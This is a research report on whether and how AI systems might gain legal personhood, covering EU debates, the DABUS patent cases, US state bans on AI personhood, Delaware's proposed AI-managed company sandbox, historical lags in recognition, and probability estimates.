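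In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposed legal status in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and blamed science fiction and sensational press coverage. They also argued that no existing model of personhood would fit. If the status resembled a human being's, a robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity and citizenship. If it resembled a company's, humans would have to represent and direct the robot.

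The first of those arguments fails, because companies have had legal personality for centuries without acquiring a right to dignity. The second is more serious. If a human directs the robot, the victim can sue that human. If nobody directs it, Chesterman's objection applies, because the robot may own nothing.

The Commission did not take up the idea. In 2019 its expert group on liability concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could be held responsible for any harm. The Parliament itself changed its position in less than four years. In October 2020 it passed a new resolution on AI liability, which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

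EU law has since put the duties on people and companies rather than giving AI systems legal status. The AI Act of 2024 regulates those who provide and use AI systems. A new directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so the manufacturer can be liable for it. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

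### Can an AI be an inventor or an author?

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, says that his AI system DABUS devised a flashing light to attract attention in emergencies and a food container with a fractal surface. In 2018 he began applying for patents that named DABUS as the inventor. The law professor Ryan Abbott led a team that filed similar applications around the world.

Thaler wanted the patents for himself, not for DABUS, on the ground that he owned the machine. If he had won everywhere, DABUS would have been named as the inventor, but Thaler would have collected any royalties and DABUS would still have been unable to sue anyone who copied the container.

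| Jurisdiction | Main decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Patent names DABUS as inventor |
| Australia | Full Federal Court, April 2022 | Thaler lost, after winning in July 2021 |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal, December 2021 | Thaler lost |
| United States | Federal appeals court, August 2022 | Thaler lost |
| New Zealand | High Court, March 2023 | Thaler lost |
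| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | Thaler lost |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | Inventor must be human, but Thaler can name himself |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025 | Thaler lost |
| Canada | Commissioner of Patents, June 2025 | Thaler lost |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 2025 | Inventor must be human, but Thaler can name himself |

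South Africa's grant is weaker than it looks because its patent office checks that the paperwork is in order but does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent. Nobody there therefore had to decide whether a machine can invent, and no court has tested the patent.

Two days after that grant, an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, gave Thaler his only victory in a judgment that set out reasons. He noted that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", which can describe a person or a thing. Five judges of the same court unanimously reversed the decision in April 2022, because the right to a patent under Australian law starts with a human inventor. The reversal removed one of the two breakthroughs that had existed in August 2021, and the High Court refused to hear an appeal in November 2022.

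The British and American courts also relied on the wording of the statutes. The UK Supreme Court said it was not deciding whether the law ought to change. US patent law calls an inventor an "individual", which the appeals court took to mean a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. The German and Swiss rulings allowed Thaler to get a patent by naming himself as the inventor and DABUS as the system he used.

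*Thaler v. Perlmutter* raised the same question for copyright. Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture of railway tracks running under a flowering archway, with another of his AI systems as its author and himself as the owner. The office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed that a human being must create a work in the first place for it to qualify for copyright. The judges pointed to provisions of the Copyright Act that make little sense for a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years and can pass to the author's widow or widower. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so Thaler's loss is final.

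A company can count as an author under the same act if its employees make something for it. The appeals court saw no contradiction, since a human still creates the work. So AI apparently wouldn't count as an author just because companies can.

Thaler's cases are modest evidence against forecasts of AI personhood. The courts read existing legal terms narrowly and left change to legislatures, as judges did in the whale and elephant cases. But Thaler's cases are little guide to how a court would respond to an AI system's own claim, because none of them involved one.

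### Four states say no

Opponents of AI personhood have had much faster results than its supporters. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, then a member of Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects and AI. It became law the same year, before ChatGPT existed. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) describes AI as almost an afterthought in early bills like this one, whose supporters were mostly worried about environmentalism and animal rights.

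| State | Date | What the law does to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting it personhood in the state |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | Leaves it out of the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant it legal personhood or recognise it as a person |
| Tennessee | Spring 2026 | Excludes it from "human being", "life" and "natural person" |

Idaho's statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, is two sentences long. The second protects companies and other entities that the state already recognised before 1 July 2022. Utah's list is the longest, covering land, bodies of water, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, focused more on AI itself, telling Bloomberg Law that "AI is going to be the future" (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

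Tennessee's wording, as reported in AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), seems aimed at level 5, because a company is not a "natural person" either. Alexander and Caviola nevertheless read all four laws as broad bans on legal personhood. In November, Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) still counted "at least four" states with explicit prohibitions.

These bans are pre-emptive and have little immediate effect. AI systems had no rights in Idaho before 2022 and have none now. According to Alexander and Caviola, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person through case law. A ban does not bind other states, and a later legislature can repeal it, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates its case when it describes such laws as closing the question permanently. A ban on personhood also does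 not rule out level 2. Idaho denies personhood to animals but still punishes cruelty to them, and it could do the same for robots.

By September 2026 legislators in twelve states had introduced bills to deny AI personhood, and the pace had picked up since 2025. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it was not among the four laws in force that September. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

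The newer bills go further than the laws in force. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from personhood and also declare them "nonsentient", and bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contain similar declarations. The bills also list things an AI may not do, such as marry, own property or hold corporate office. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and has remarked that a talking donkey would still not be a human. A legislature can decide who may be a company director, though it is doubtful that it can settle by statute what is sentient.

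Some Democrats also support denying AI legal personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing such a bill in Kentucky, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

*Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, which summarises the first detailed study of these bills, reports that many share almost identical wording and finds ample evidence of coordination between states. The twelve states therefore represent far fewer than twelve independent judgements about AI. The study also found virtually no organised opposition, so a legislator who votes for such a bill offends hardly anyone, which helps to explain votes like Oklahoma's.

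*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article, points out that the states banning AI personhood have also adopted laws treating embryos as people. It asks why an AI's potential should count for nothing if an embryo's potential makes it a person. Supporters of the embryo laws would reply that an embryo is already a human being. Still, the laws show that these legislatures are willing to extend personhood in some cases.

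### Companies without members

The moral route has led mostly to articles and bans. Lawyers taking the instrumental route have looked for ways to put AI in charge of a company, which is already a legal person.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law might let a program control a company. Under his proposal, someone sets up an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member. She gives it an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers the program and some money to the company, then resigns. The LLC still exists and owns the money, but it has no members, and the program decides what it does.

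The difficulty is that many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replied that this is a default rule under the model statute many states have copied. The drafters listed the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this one is not on the list. He suggested that if a court disagreed, two LLCs could each become the only member of the other, so that each would have a member without any human being involved as one.

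Other lawyers disagreed about whether this would work. Lynn LoPucki thought it would and found that alarming, because a program that controls a company has no body to imprison and may have little to lose by breaking the law. Matthew Scherer thought Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept a result the drafters plainly never intended. No court seems to have ruled on a memberless LLC, so Bayern's argument is still an untested reading of the law and doesn't yet count as recognition.

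The idea has nonetheless had influence. In promoting Delaware's bill, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a 2023 *Science* essay that Nay co-wrote. The essay found no clear obstacle in several states' laws to a company run by an AI agent with no human in charge.

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. They start from the problem that a victim cannot sue an AI without knowing which AI did the harm, and AI agents can copy themselves, merge or disappear. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and each action would be traceable to the company and so to its human owners.

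The A-corp is also meant to sort AI agents into units that a court can deal with. Agents that control a company's money have a reason not to share it with agents that have different goals, which might waste it or lose it in a lawsuit. A company would therefore tend to contain agents with the same goals, and fining it would give them a reason to behave. This depends on the agents having stable goals and caring about money, and there is still little evidence of either. Alexander and Caviola, who think today's language models probably should not be legal persons, call for research into whether legal incentives would influence an AI.

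### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, so its company law matters well beyond the state. In July 2025 its governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution to develop a "sandbox", a programme in which companies can test AI under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, sets out the sandbox and a new entity, the AIC.

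Suppose a Delaware software company wants an AI agent to run a business selling code. The company applies to a committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice. The application must list every rule the company wants to be exempt from, and the agency in charge of a rule can veto that exemption. Criminal and consumer protection law always apply. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

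If the committee agrees, the software company forms an AIC and becomes its only member, roughly the equivalent of an owner in an ordinary LLC. The draft would also allow a human to be the member instead, but only Delaware entities can apply to the sandbox, so during the trial the member would always be another company. The draft also blocks both of Bayern's methods, because an AIC with no member dissolves and one AIC cannot be the member of another.

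As manager, the AI agent runs the business from day to day and must document every action in a signed record. The draft defines an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions in pursuit of "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime.

The AIC is an entity distinct from its member. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It can pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Before dealing with a customer, it must disclose that it is part of a temporary test and that the state does not endorse it.

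The member has to put in enough cash for the AIC to pay its debts. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The draft lets the secretary of state set this minimum. The figure matters because $10,000, for example, would cover little of the loss if an AI agent ruined someone's business. If the capital runs short, the member must add more, and creditors can enforce this.

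In return, the member is generally not liable for what the AIC does. The exceptions are fraud, wilful violations of the law, and letting the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, finds this protection too generous.

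Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. One useful provision in the draft presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it retains or can derive from its training, which could be a great deal for a large language model. It also presumes that the agent intends whatever consequences a prudent human would have foreseen.

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well. She has also been open about the state's financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax.

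None of this is law yet. Nobody had introduced the proposal in the General Assembly when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described it on 19 November. Spotlight Delaware reported that legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it passes in 2027, the lag will be 13 years from Bayern's article, or two years from the governor's resolution, which is the same lag as for the first LLC law.

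The plan also has an opponent in Washington, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On 26 October he wrote to Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn is concerned that the draft would exempt many company-submitted records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

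### Who would hold the rights?

An AIC would be at level 4, and the rights would belong to the company. The AI agent would not reach even level 2, since the draft contains no protection for it.

If a customer fails to pay, the AIC holds the claim and receives any money recovered. The agent can decide to distribute the AIC's profit, but all distributions go to the member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the Delaware General Assembly draft only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so an agent running the company could not decide to sue over an unpaid invoice. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez may be describing a different version of the draft, or the drafters may change this rule.

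Hoel and Aguirre argue that the AIC would give the agent a company's rights "in practice", and they see this as a slippery slope towards AI systems that disempower humans. They have a point about control, since an agent that signs the contracts and moves the money has much of what makes property useful, whoever owns it on paper. But the member can retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time, and a human chief executive also controls a company's assets without owning them.

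The draft is less clear about duties. It makes the operating agreement binding on the agent, the AIC and its member, and it defines "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. Someone who thinks a single duty is enough for legal personhood could argue that the agent would be a person with duties and no rights, but that seems to read too much into a drafting convenience like Virginia's pedestrian rights for delivery robots. The draft does not let anyone sue the agent or penalise it, and only the AIC and the member can enforce the agreement.

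The four state bans probably would not prevent another state from copying Delaware. Alexander and Caviola note that the bans do not address whether a company can have a manager that is not a person. Idaho could therefore create its own AIC, though it might want to leave out the line calling the manager a person. The newer bills are a bigger obstacle because a state that bars AI from corporate office would have to amend that law first.

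AI agents are running businesses without any new legal form. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco, open since April 2026, where an agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires staff. Delaware's sandbox would give such an agent's decisions a formal place in company law, but the agent would be no harder to switch off. Every applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent, and must do so if the committee removes it from the sandbox.

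## What has sped recognition up, and what has held it back?

Recognition has tended to come quickly when somebody stood to profit from it and a single legislature could grant it, and slowly when it would have taken property from powerful owners. Both patterns have exceptions, and it is hard to tell causes from coincidences when each history happened only once. The most useful evidence is testimony from the time in which people gave their reasons, and laws with wording copied from other laws. A war or new constitution shortly before recognition is much weaker evidence.

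### Money and rival states

Delaware's interest in the AIC is partly financial. The state collects over $2 billion in taxes and fees from the more than 2 million companies that have their legal home there, according to Spotlight Delaware. Elon Musk and others have attacked its reputation with businesses, which gives it a reason to offer something its rivals lack. But the AIC would bring in little at first. If each one paid $1,000 a year, Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise its company revenue by 1 per cent. By comparison, fewer than a hundred businesses became LLCs before the 1988 tax ruling.

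It is harder to show that businesses asked for the AIC. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox. Cuban's post can't have prompted the plan, because Meyer had signed the resolution that led to it nine months earlier.

The evidence is firmer for the LLC, because letters from the time record who wanted the new form and why. But commercial demand is not always enough. Small firms had an obvious use for the European Private Company, but the proposal failed because a company law for the whole EU needed broad agreement among governments. Recognition can also happen without commercial demand. Spain made the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person within three years, although nobody expected to earn fees from it.

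Rivalry between jurisdictions seems to help only when the first to act gains something. Hamilton Brothers, an oil company, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals, could both choose among fifty states. Hamilton Brothers got its LLC law in the second state it tried, while the Nonhuman Rights Project has not yet freed a client. A state that recognised an elephant's right to liberty could expect more lawsuits and no fees. Even though LLCs bring in fees, no other state passed an LLC law for eight years after Florida did in 1982.

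### Removing one obstacle

In the business cases, the best-supported cause of faster recognition is the 1988 tax ruling. Only Florida copied Wyoming's LLC law in the eleven years before the ruling, and every other state did so in the eight years after. The 1986 tax reform, which gave profitable businesses a new reason to want LLCs, probably contributed too. The two changes came so close together that the adoption dates don't show how much each one mattered.

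Georgia's fetal personhood law is a simpler example of the same process. The state passed it in 2019, but it took effect only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, within a month of that decision.

Removing an obstacle can also make recognition less likely, if it gives people another way to get what they want. In the United States, the Mineral King ruling made legal rights for nature less likely by letting conservation groups sue through their members. Something similar may be happening with AI in Europe. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, argues that EU law now treats AI as a product, and that this lets insurers cover the harm it causes. If victims can collect from a manufacturer's insurer, the best practical argument for "electronic persons" becomes much weaker.

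### Constitutions, settlements and wars

Ecuador gave nature rights while it was already rewriting its constitution, so campaigners did not have to persuade anyone to reopen it. But countries usually rewrite their constitutions without recognising a new kind of rights-holder. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, puts the number of countries with some form of rights for nature at six, and far more have written new constitutions since Stone's article. Chile's voters rejected a draft constitution that included rights for nature. New York's constitutional convention of 1846 approved married women's property rights, then reversed the decision three days later.

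In New Zealand the causal link is clearer, because legal personality was one of the terms on which the Crown and Māori tribes settled their disputes. Even there, only three natural features have become legal persons, although the Crown has settled dozens of historical claims.

War was plainly a cause of abolition in the United States. The House passed the Thirteenth Amendment with only two votes more than the required two-thirds, and it would have failed if the seceded states had still had members sitting in Congress. The evidence that the Jamaican rising of 1831–32 hastened abolition is less conclusive. The British Parliament abolished slavery less than two years later, but an election had also brought in many members who had pledged to support abolition.

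War seems to have helped women's suffrage along in its later stages without being necessary for it. British women first won the parliamentary vote in 1918, the last year of the First World War, and American women won theirs nationally in 1920, but many American states had already given women significant voting rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime, in 1893. War can also fail to bring recognition, as when the American War of Independence left slavery in place across the South.

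### Examples to copy

When two laws have the same wording, one almost certainly influenced the other. Wyoming's LLC law began as a failed Alaska bill, and many of the bills against AI personhood are nearly identical.

The evidence that one ruling influenced another is weaker when they don't share wording. Liebman cites an Argentine court's 2023 declaration that a cougar was a "subject of rights", seven years after another Argentine judge freed the chimpanzee Cecilia. The first ruling may have encouraged the second, but the dates alone don't prove it. American judges have not followed the Cecilia ruling, though it was available to them too.

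People can also reject a reform that already works in neighbouring countries. In 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against women's suffrage, although women could already vote in every large country bordering Switzerland.

### Owners and liability

The West India planters defended slavery as owners of property and delayed abolition for decades. Idaho's agriculture industry acted against personhood for animals before anyone in the state had demanded it. Liebman went through recordings of the hearings on the state's 2022 ban on nonhuman personhood and found that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told senators the industry had brought the issue to her, worried about personhood for farm animals. When asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking this, Nichols called the bill "proactive".

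As examples of trouble elsewhere, Nichols cited an orangutan that had supposedly kept its legal personhood when it moved to Florida, and a planned robot brothel in Texas that would supposedly give its robots workers' rights. Liebman regards such stories as apocryphal. The first draft of the bill denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes human beings. Nichols corrected this, and the bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

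The testimony is good evidence of why Idaho had a bill, but not of why 80 legislators voted for it. One senator who spoke in favour said he loved his tractor but it didn't count as a person. The testimony is also better evidence of why the bill existed than what Nichols has said since. In an email quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Nichols gave reasons that included individual accountability and the confusion of giving machines the same standing in court as humans or companies, but didn't mention the farmers.

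Utah is a partial exception. The sponsor of its bill, Walt Brooks, said the idea came from a constituent and that he laughed at it at first. He became concerned after reading about environmentalists who used legal personhood as a "weapon". Brooks mentioned dairy farming, but nothing in Liebman's account suggests the industry asked for the bill.

Owners accept recognition more easily when they also gain from it. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. In New York, men who lost control of their wives' property could protect what they left to their daughters. A right for AIs not to be owned would take away developers' product, but the AIC would limit developers' liability, so the same firm could sensibly lobby against the right and for the AIC.

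Concern about liability helped defeat the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons. Novelli and colleagues report the common criticism that the proposal would let manufacturers and developers avoid responsibility for what their systems did. They acknowledge that companies pose the same problem, but company law at least encourages people to invest together, and it is less obvious what an AI's separate personality would encourage. It is hard to say how much the liability argument mattered, because critics had other objections.

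Limited liability has been an attraction as often as an obstacle. It was the purpose of Britain's 1855 act and a large part of the LLC's appeal. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter of Delaware's bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is what would attract companies to the sandbox. The outcome seems to depend on whether the people who would bear the losses are organised enough to object. Ehrett wants legislators and courts to reaffirm ordinary product liability for AI, which would leave the losses with its makers and sellers.

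### Early defeats in court

Two men sued for a marriage licence in Minnesota in 1970. The US Supreme Court dismissed their case in one sentence in 1972, and judges were still citing that sentence against same-sex couples four decades later. Lawyers seeking rights for animals have a similar problem. In New York, the argument about duties that defeated the chimpanzee Tommy's case in 2014 reappeared when the elephant Happy lost in 2022.

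Citations show that later judges found a precedent useful, but not that they would have decided differently without it. Colorado's justices, for example, said they would have ruled against the elephants under either of the legal approaches put to them. An early defeat is also not always decisive. The Minnesota case did not bind the Massachusetts court that allowed same-sex marriage in 2003, because that court relied on its own state's constitution.

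For AI, the main adverse precedents are the cases Stephen Thaler lost when he tried to have AI systems recognised as an inventor in patent law and an author in copyright law. A court could distinguish them from a claim that an AI made on its own behalf, but a judge who wanted to reject that claim could still cite them.

### Courts or legislatures?

Every recognised business form won its status through legislation. Abolition and women's suffrage also came mainly from legislatures and voters. Courts have been more willing to grant new kinds of recognition to animals, rivers and machines, but these rulings have often not lasted.

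| Court ruling | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Hawaii, 1993 | Voters let the legislature restrict marriage | 5 years |
| Same-sex marriage, Massachusetts, 2003 | Ruling stood | – |
| Cecilia the chimpanzee, Argentina, 2016 | Ruling stood because nobody appealed | – |
| Ganges and Yamuna, India, 2017 | Supreme Court stayed the ruling | Under 4 months |
| AI as inventor, Australia, 2021 | Appeal judges reversed the ruling | 9 months |
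| Estrellita the monkey, Ecuador, 2022 | Ruling stood | – |
| Frozen embryos, Alabama, 2024 | Legislature gave IVF providers immunity | 3 weeks |

Four of the seven lost much or all of their effect within five years. The seven are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the proportion is only suggestive. Legislation may also last longer simply because legislatures wait until most of the opposition has gone.

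In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), the law professor Nadia Banteka collected US decisions on whether artificial entities, such as companies, were legal persons, and counted the conditions the judges relied on. According to Novelli and colleagues' summary of the results, judges looked first at whether a statute made the entity a person. They also asked whether it could sue and be sued, and whether it was a group of individuals acting together.

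The second of these conditions is circular, because an entity can normally sue only if it is already a legal person. Judges were also inconsistent. One might stress an entity's ability to own property and make contracts, and another its ability to outlive its members, without explaining why that ability mattered more.

Novelli and colleagues infer from Banteka's data that American courts are unlikely to recognise an AI as a person unless a legislature acts first. The conclusion seems right, but the data support it less strongly than Novelli and colleagues suggest. Most artificial entities in court are companies and public bodies, and nearly all of those exist because of a statute, so judges would often cite statutes whatever they thought about an entity that had none. The animal cases are a better test because the lawyers usually had no helpful statute to cite. American courts have turned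 them down every time.

Judges in those cases have repeatedly told the lawyers to ask a legislature instead. Liebman thinks this is a mistake. In the two legislative debates Liebman studied, in Idaho and Utah, legislators relied on false stories and misunderstood what campaigners wanted, so a judge has little reason to assume that legislators will consider the matter more carefully. That is a fair criticism of Idaho and Utah, but opponents of personhood introduced both states' bills. New Zealand's Parliament, by contrast, acted on its forest and its river only after years of negotiation.

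### How long do bans last?

Same-sex marriage is the best-documented case of laws that tried to rule out a status in advance. The Hawaii court ruled in 1993 that refusing a marriage licence to a same-sex couple was discrimination by sex. The ruling did not lead to any same-sex couple marrying there, but opponents elsewhere began trying to prevent such marriages. Congress passed a law in 1996 that defined marriage for federal purposes as between a man and a woman, and Alaska's voters added a similar definition to their state constitution in 1998. Both measures came before any country let same-sex couples marry, which the Netherlands was the first to do in 2001.

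According to the Pew Research Center, only three states had constitutional bans on same-sex marriage by the time of the Massachusetts ruling in November 2003, and 26 more adopted them in the next five years. North Carolina became the thirtieth in 2012. Given the timing, the ruling very likely prompted many of the bans. Campaigners for AI rights might therefore expect a first victory in one state to lead to bans in others, including states that had never considered the question.

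State bans on same-sex marriage were popular. Ballotpedia's *History of same-sex marriage ballot measures* lists 34 statewide measures on restricting marriage to a man and a woman, of which 31 passed. In Mississippi 86 per cent voted yes. Yet none was enforceable after June 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. By then the median ban, from 2004, had been in its state's constitution for about 11 years, and the oldest for 17.

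It is hard to tell how much the bans delayed same-sex marriage, because most of the states that adopted them would have been slow to legalise it anyway. Two votes in 2012 allow a rough comparison. Minnesotans narrowly rejected a ban, and their legislature legalised same-sex marriage the next year. North Carolinians approved one, and same-sex couples there could not marry until a federal court ruling in October 2014, about 14 months later than in Minnesota. North Carolina was also the more conservative state, so the ban may not have caused even that delay.

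No state's voters repealed a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage before 2015. Voters have since done so in Nevada, California, Colorado and, last month, Virginia (WTVR, *Virginia same-sex marriage constitutional amendment passes, AP projects*, 2026). Hawaii's voters also withdrew the power to ban same-sex marriage that they had given their legislature in 1998. California adopted its ban with 52 per cent of the vote and repealed it with 63 per cent. Same-sex marriage had been legal in Virginia since 2014 (Sugg, *Virginia votes to officially remove same-sex marriage ban from state constitution*, 2026), so the state's 2006 ban was in effect for eight years but stayed in the constitution for twenty. The Movement Advancement Project counted 27 constitutional bans still on the books before the Virginia vote (*Marriage Bans*, 2026), which leaves 26.

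The bans on AI personhood are easier to repeal. They are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can change by a simple majority, whereas the marriage bans were in state constitutions. Liebman does not even count North Dakota's law as a true ban, because it only defines "person" for the purpose of reading the state's other laws. (The original bill would have denied personhood to corporations too.)

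But AI bans are much harder to overturn in court. Same-sex couples were already persons under the US Constitution, so they could argue that a state was denying them equal treatment. An AI system would first have to establish that it was a person, which the bans deny. Federal courts had struck down many of the marriage bans by 2015, when a single Supreme Court ruling ended the rest. Without a similar ruling or an act of Congress, opponents of the AI bans would have to win in each state separately.

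Florida's ban on local rights of nature shows that such bans can work, since it led a judge to dismiss the lawsuit brought for Orange County's waters. Liebman points out that the ban was part of a much larger water pollution bill that passed both houses unanimously, so it is unclear how many legislators cared about that provision.

### Close votes and fading attention

Most of the evidence so far can show only that one thing followed another. To measure cause, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared ballot measures that barely passed with ones that barely failed. A measure that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 per cent, apart from the result. If the two groups fare differently decades later, the vote is the likely reason.

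Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 American state policies put to close referendums since 1900, nearly all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades, and the gap hardly narrowed after that.

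Campaigners do try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on local votes about land conservation and found that places where a measure barely failed went on to hold an average of about 0.5 more referendums.

Declining public attention best explains Freitas-Groff's data. Interest is unusually high around a referendum and then falls, so whatever is in place tends to stay. This effect was similar for important and unimportant policies, but weaker for those with a lot of news coverage. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters came to like a policy because they had it.

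That may be why the marriage bans were so short-lived by comparison. Marriage stayed in the news throughout, and campaigners kept bringing cases. Federal courts also ended the thirty bans within about two years of one another, on similar constitutional grounds, so they shouldn't be counted as thirty separate examples of a ban failing to last.

Unlike the marriage bans, the bans on AI personhood have so far attracted little public attention. Idaho passed its ban before most people had used a chatbot, and hardly anyone has organised against the later bills. These laws could easily last for decades if the public continues to pay little attention. If AI rights become a major political issue, the marriage bans are a better guide to how hard people will fight over the AI bans.

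Freitas-Groff's estimate doesn't apply directly to Idaho, because the vote there was not close. A policy with wide support would often have passed later anyway, so passing it early makes less difference. Freitas-Groff calculates that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support.

The estimate is more directly relevant to Delaware. The AIC bill will need three-fifths of each house, so it could fail by a vote or two. The evidence on legislation is thinner than on referendums, but it suggests that where there is room to bargain, a failed bill often returns in a weaker form. A narrow defeat in 2027 might therefore lead to an AIC with less protection for its owner, whereas a narrow defeat in a referendum would be more likely to end the effort altogether.

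### Which of these apply to AI in 2026?

Companies managed by AI have several of the advantages that helped the LLC, including a state that wants the fees and a familiar legal form to adapt. As Alexander and Caviola read them, the bans in force also leave this route largely open. Rights for AI systems themselves have almost none of these advantages and face most of the obstacles.

| Factor | Companies managed by AI (level 4) | Rights held by an AI itself (levels 3 and 5) |
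|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand and fee income | Fee motive clear, demand uncertain | Absent |
| Competition between jurisdictions | Present, especially for Delaware | Absent, and states are copying bans instead |
| Ruling that removes one obstacle | None yet | None yet |
| Constitution-making or settlement | Not needed | None under way that includes AI |
| War or political upheaval | No clear link | No clear link |
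| Working model to copy | Strong: the LLC | Weak: rivers and a few animals |
| Owners' economic interests | Mostly favourable | Strongly opposed at level 5 |
| Fear of lost liability | Present | Present if the AI would replace its maker as defendant |
| Adverse precedents | Few | Animal cases, and Thaler's to a lesser extent |
| Pre-emptive bans | Little effect so far, but newer bills would bar AI from corporate office | In force in four states |

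## What probabilities do the historical lags give for AI?

If AI follows the average pace of past moral campaigns, there is about a 24 per cent chance that a legislature or court will give an AI system a right of its own by the end of 2034. The chance is roughly 40 to 67 per cent for a new kind of AI-managed company, and about 6 per cent for a status close to a human being's. These figures assume that AI resembles the earlier cases, and some of the figures would halve or double with other defensible choices of cases and dates.

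### The lags in one table

The table gives two lags for each campaign on the moral route: the years to the first binding recognition, however local or limited, and the years to fuller or national recognition. Business forms have a single lag, to first adoption, because a company that one state recognises is already a complete legal person there. A plus sign marks a lag that has not yet ended.

| Case | Clock starts | First recognition | Fuller or national recognition |
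|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral route** | | | |
| Abolition, Britain | 1787 | 46 | 51 |
| Abolition, United States | 1775 | 5 | 90 |
| Married women's property, New York | 1837 | 11 | 23 |
| Married women's property, England | 1855 | 15 | 27 |
| Women's vote, New Zealand | 1869 | 24 | 24 |
| Women's vote, Britain | 1866 | 52 | 62 |
| Women's vote, United States | 1848 | 21 | 72 |
| Women's vote, Switzerland | 1880s | About 75 | About 85 |
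| Rights of nature, any country | 1972 | 34 | 36 |
| Rights of animals, any country | 1993 | 23 | 33+ |
| Fetal personhood, United States | 1973 | 16 | 53+ |
| **Instrumental route** | | | |
| Incorporation by registration, Britain | 1837 | 7 | – |
| General limited liability, Britain | 1837 | 18 | – |
| European Company | 1970 | 31 | – |
| LLC, United States | 1975 | 2 | – |
| Benefit corporation, United States | 2006 | 4 | – |
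| Blockchain-based LLC, United States | 2013 | 5 | – |
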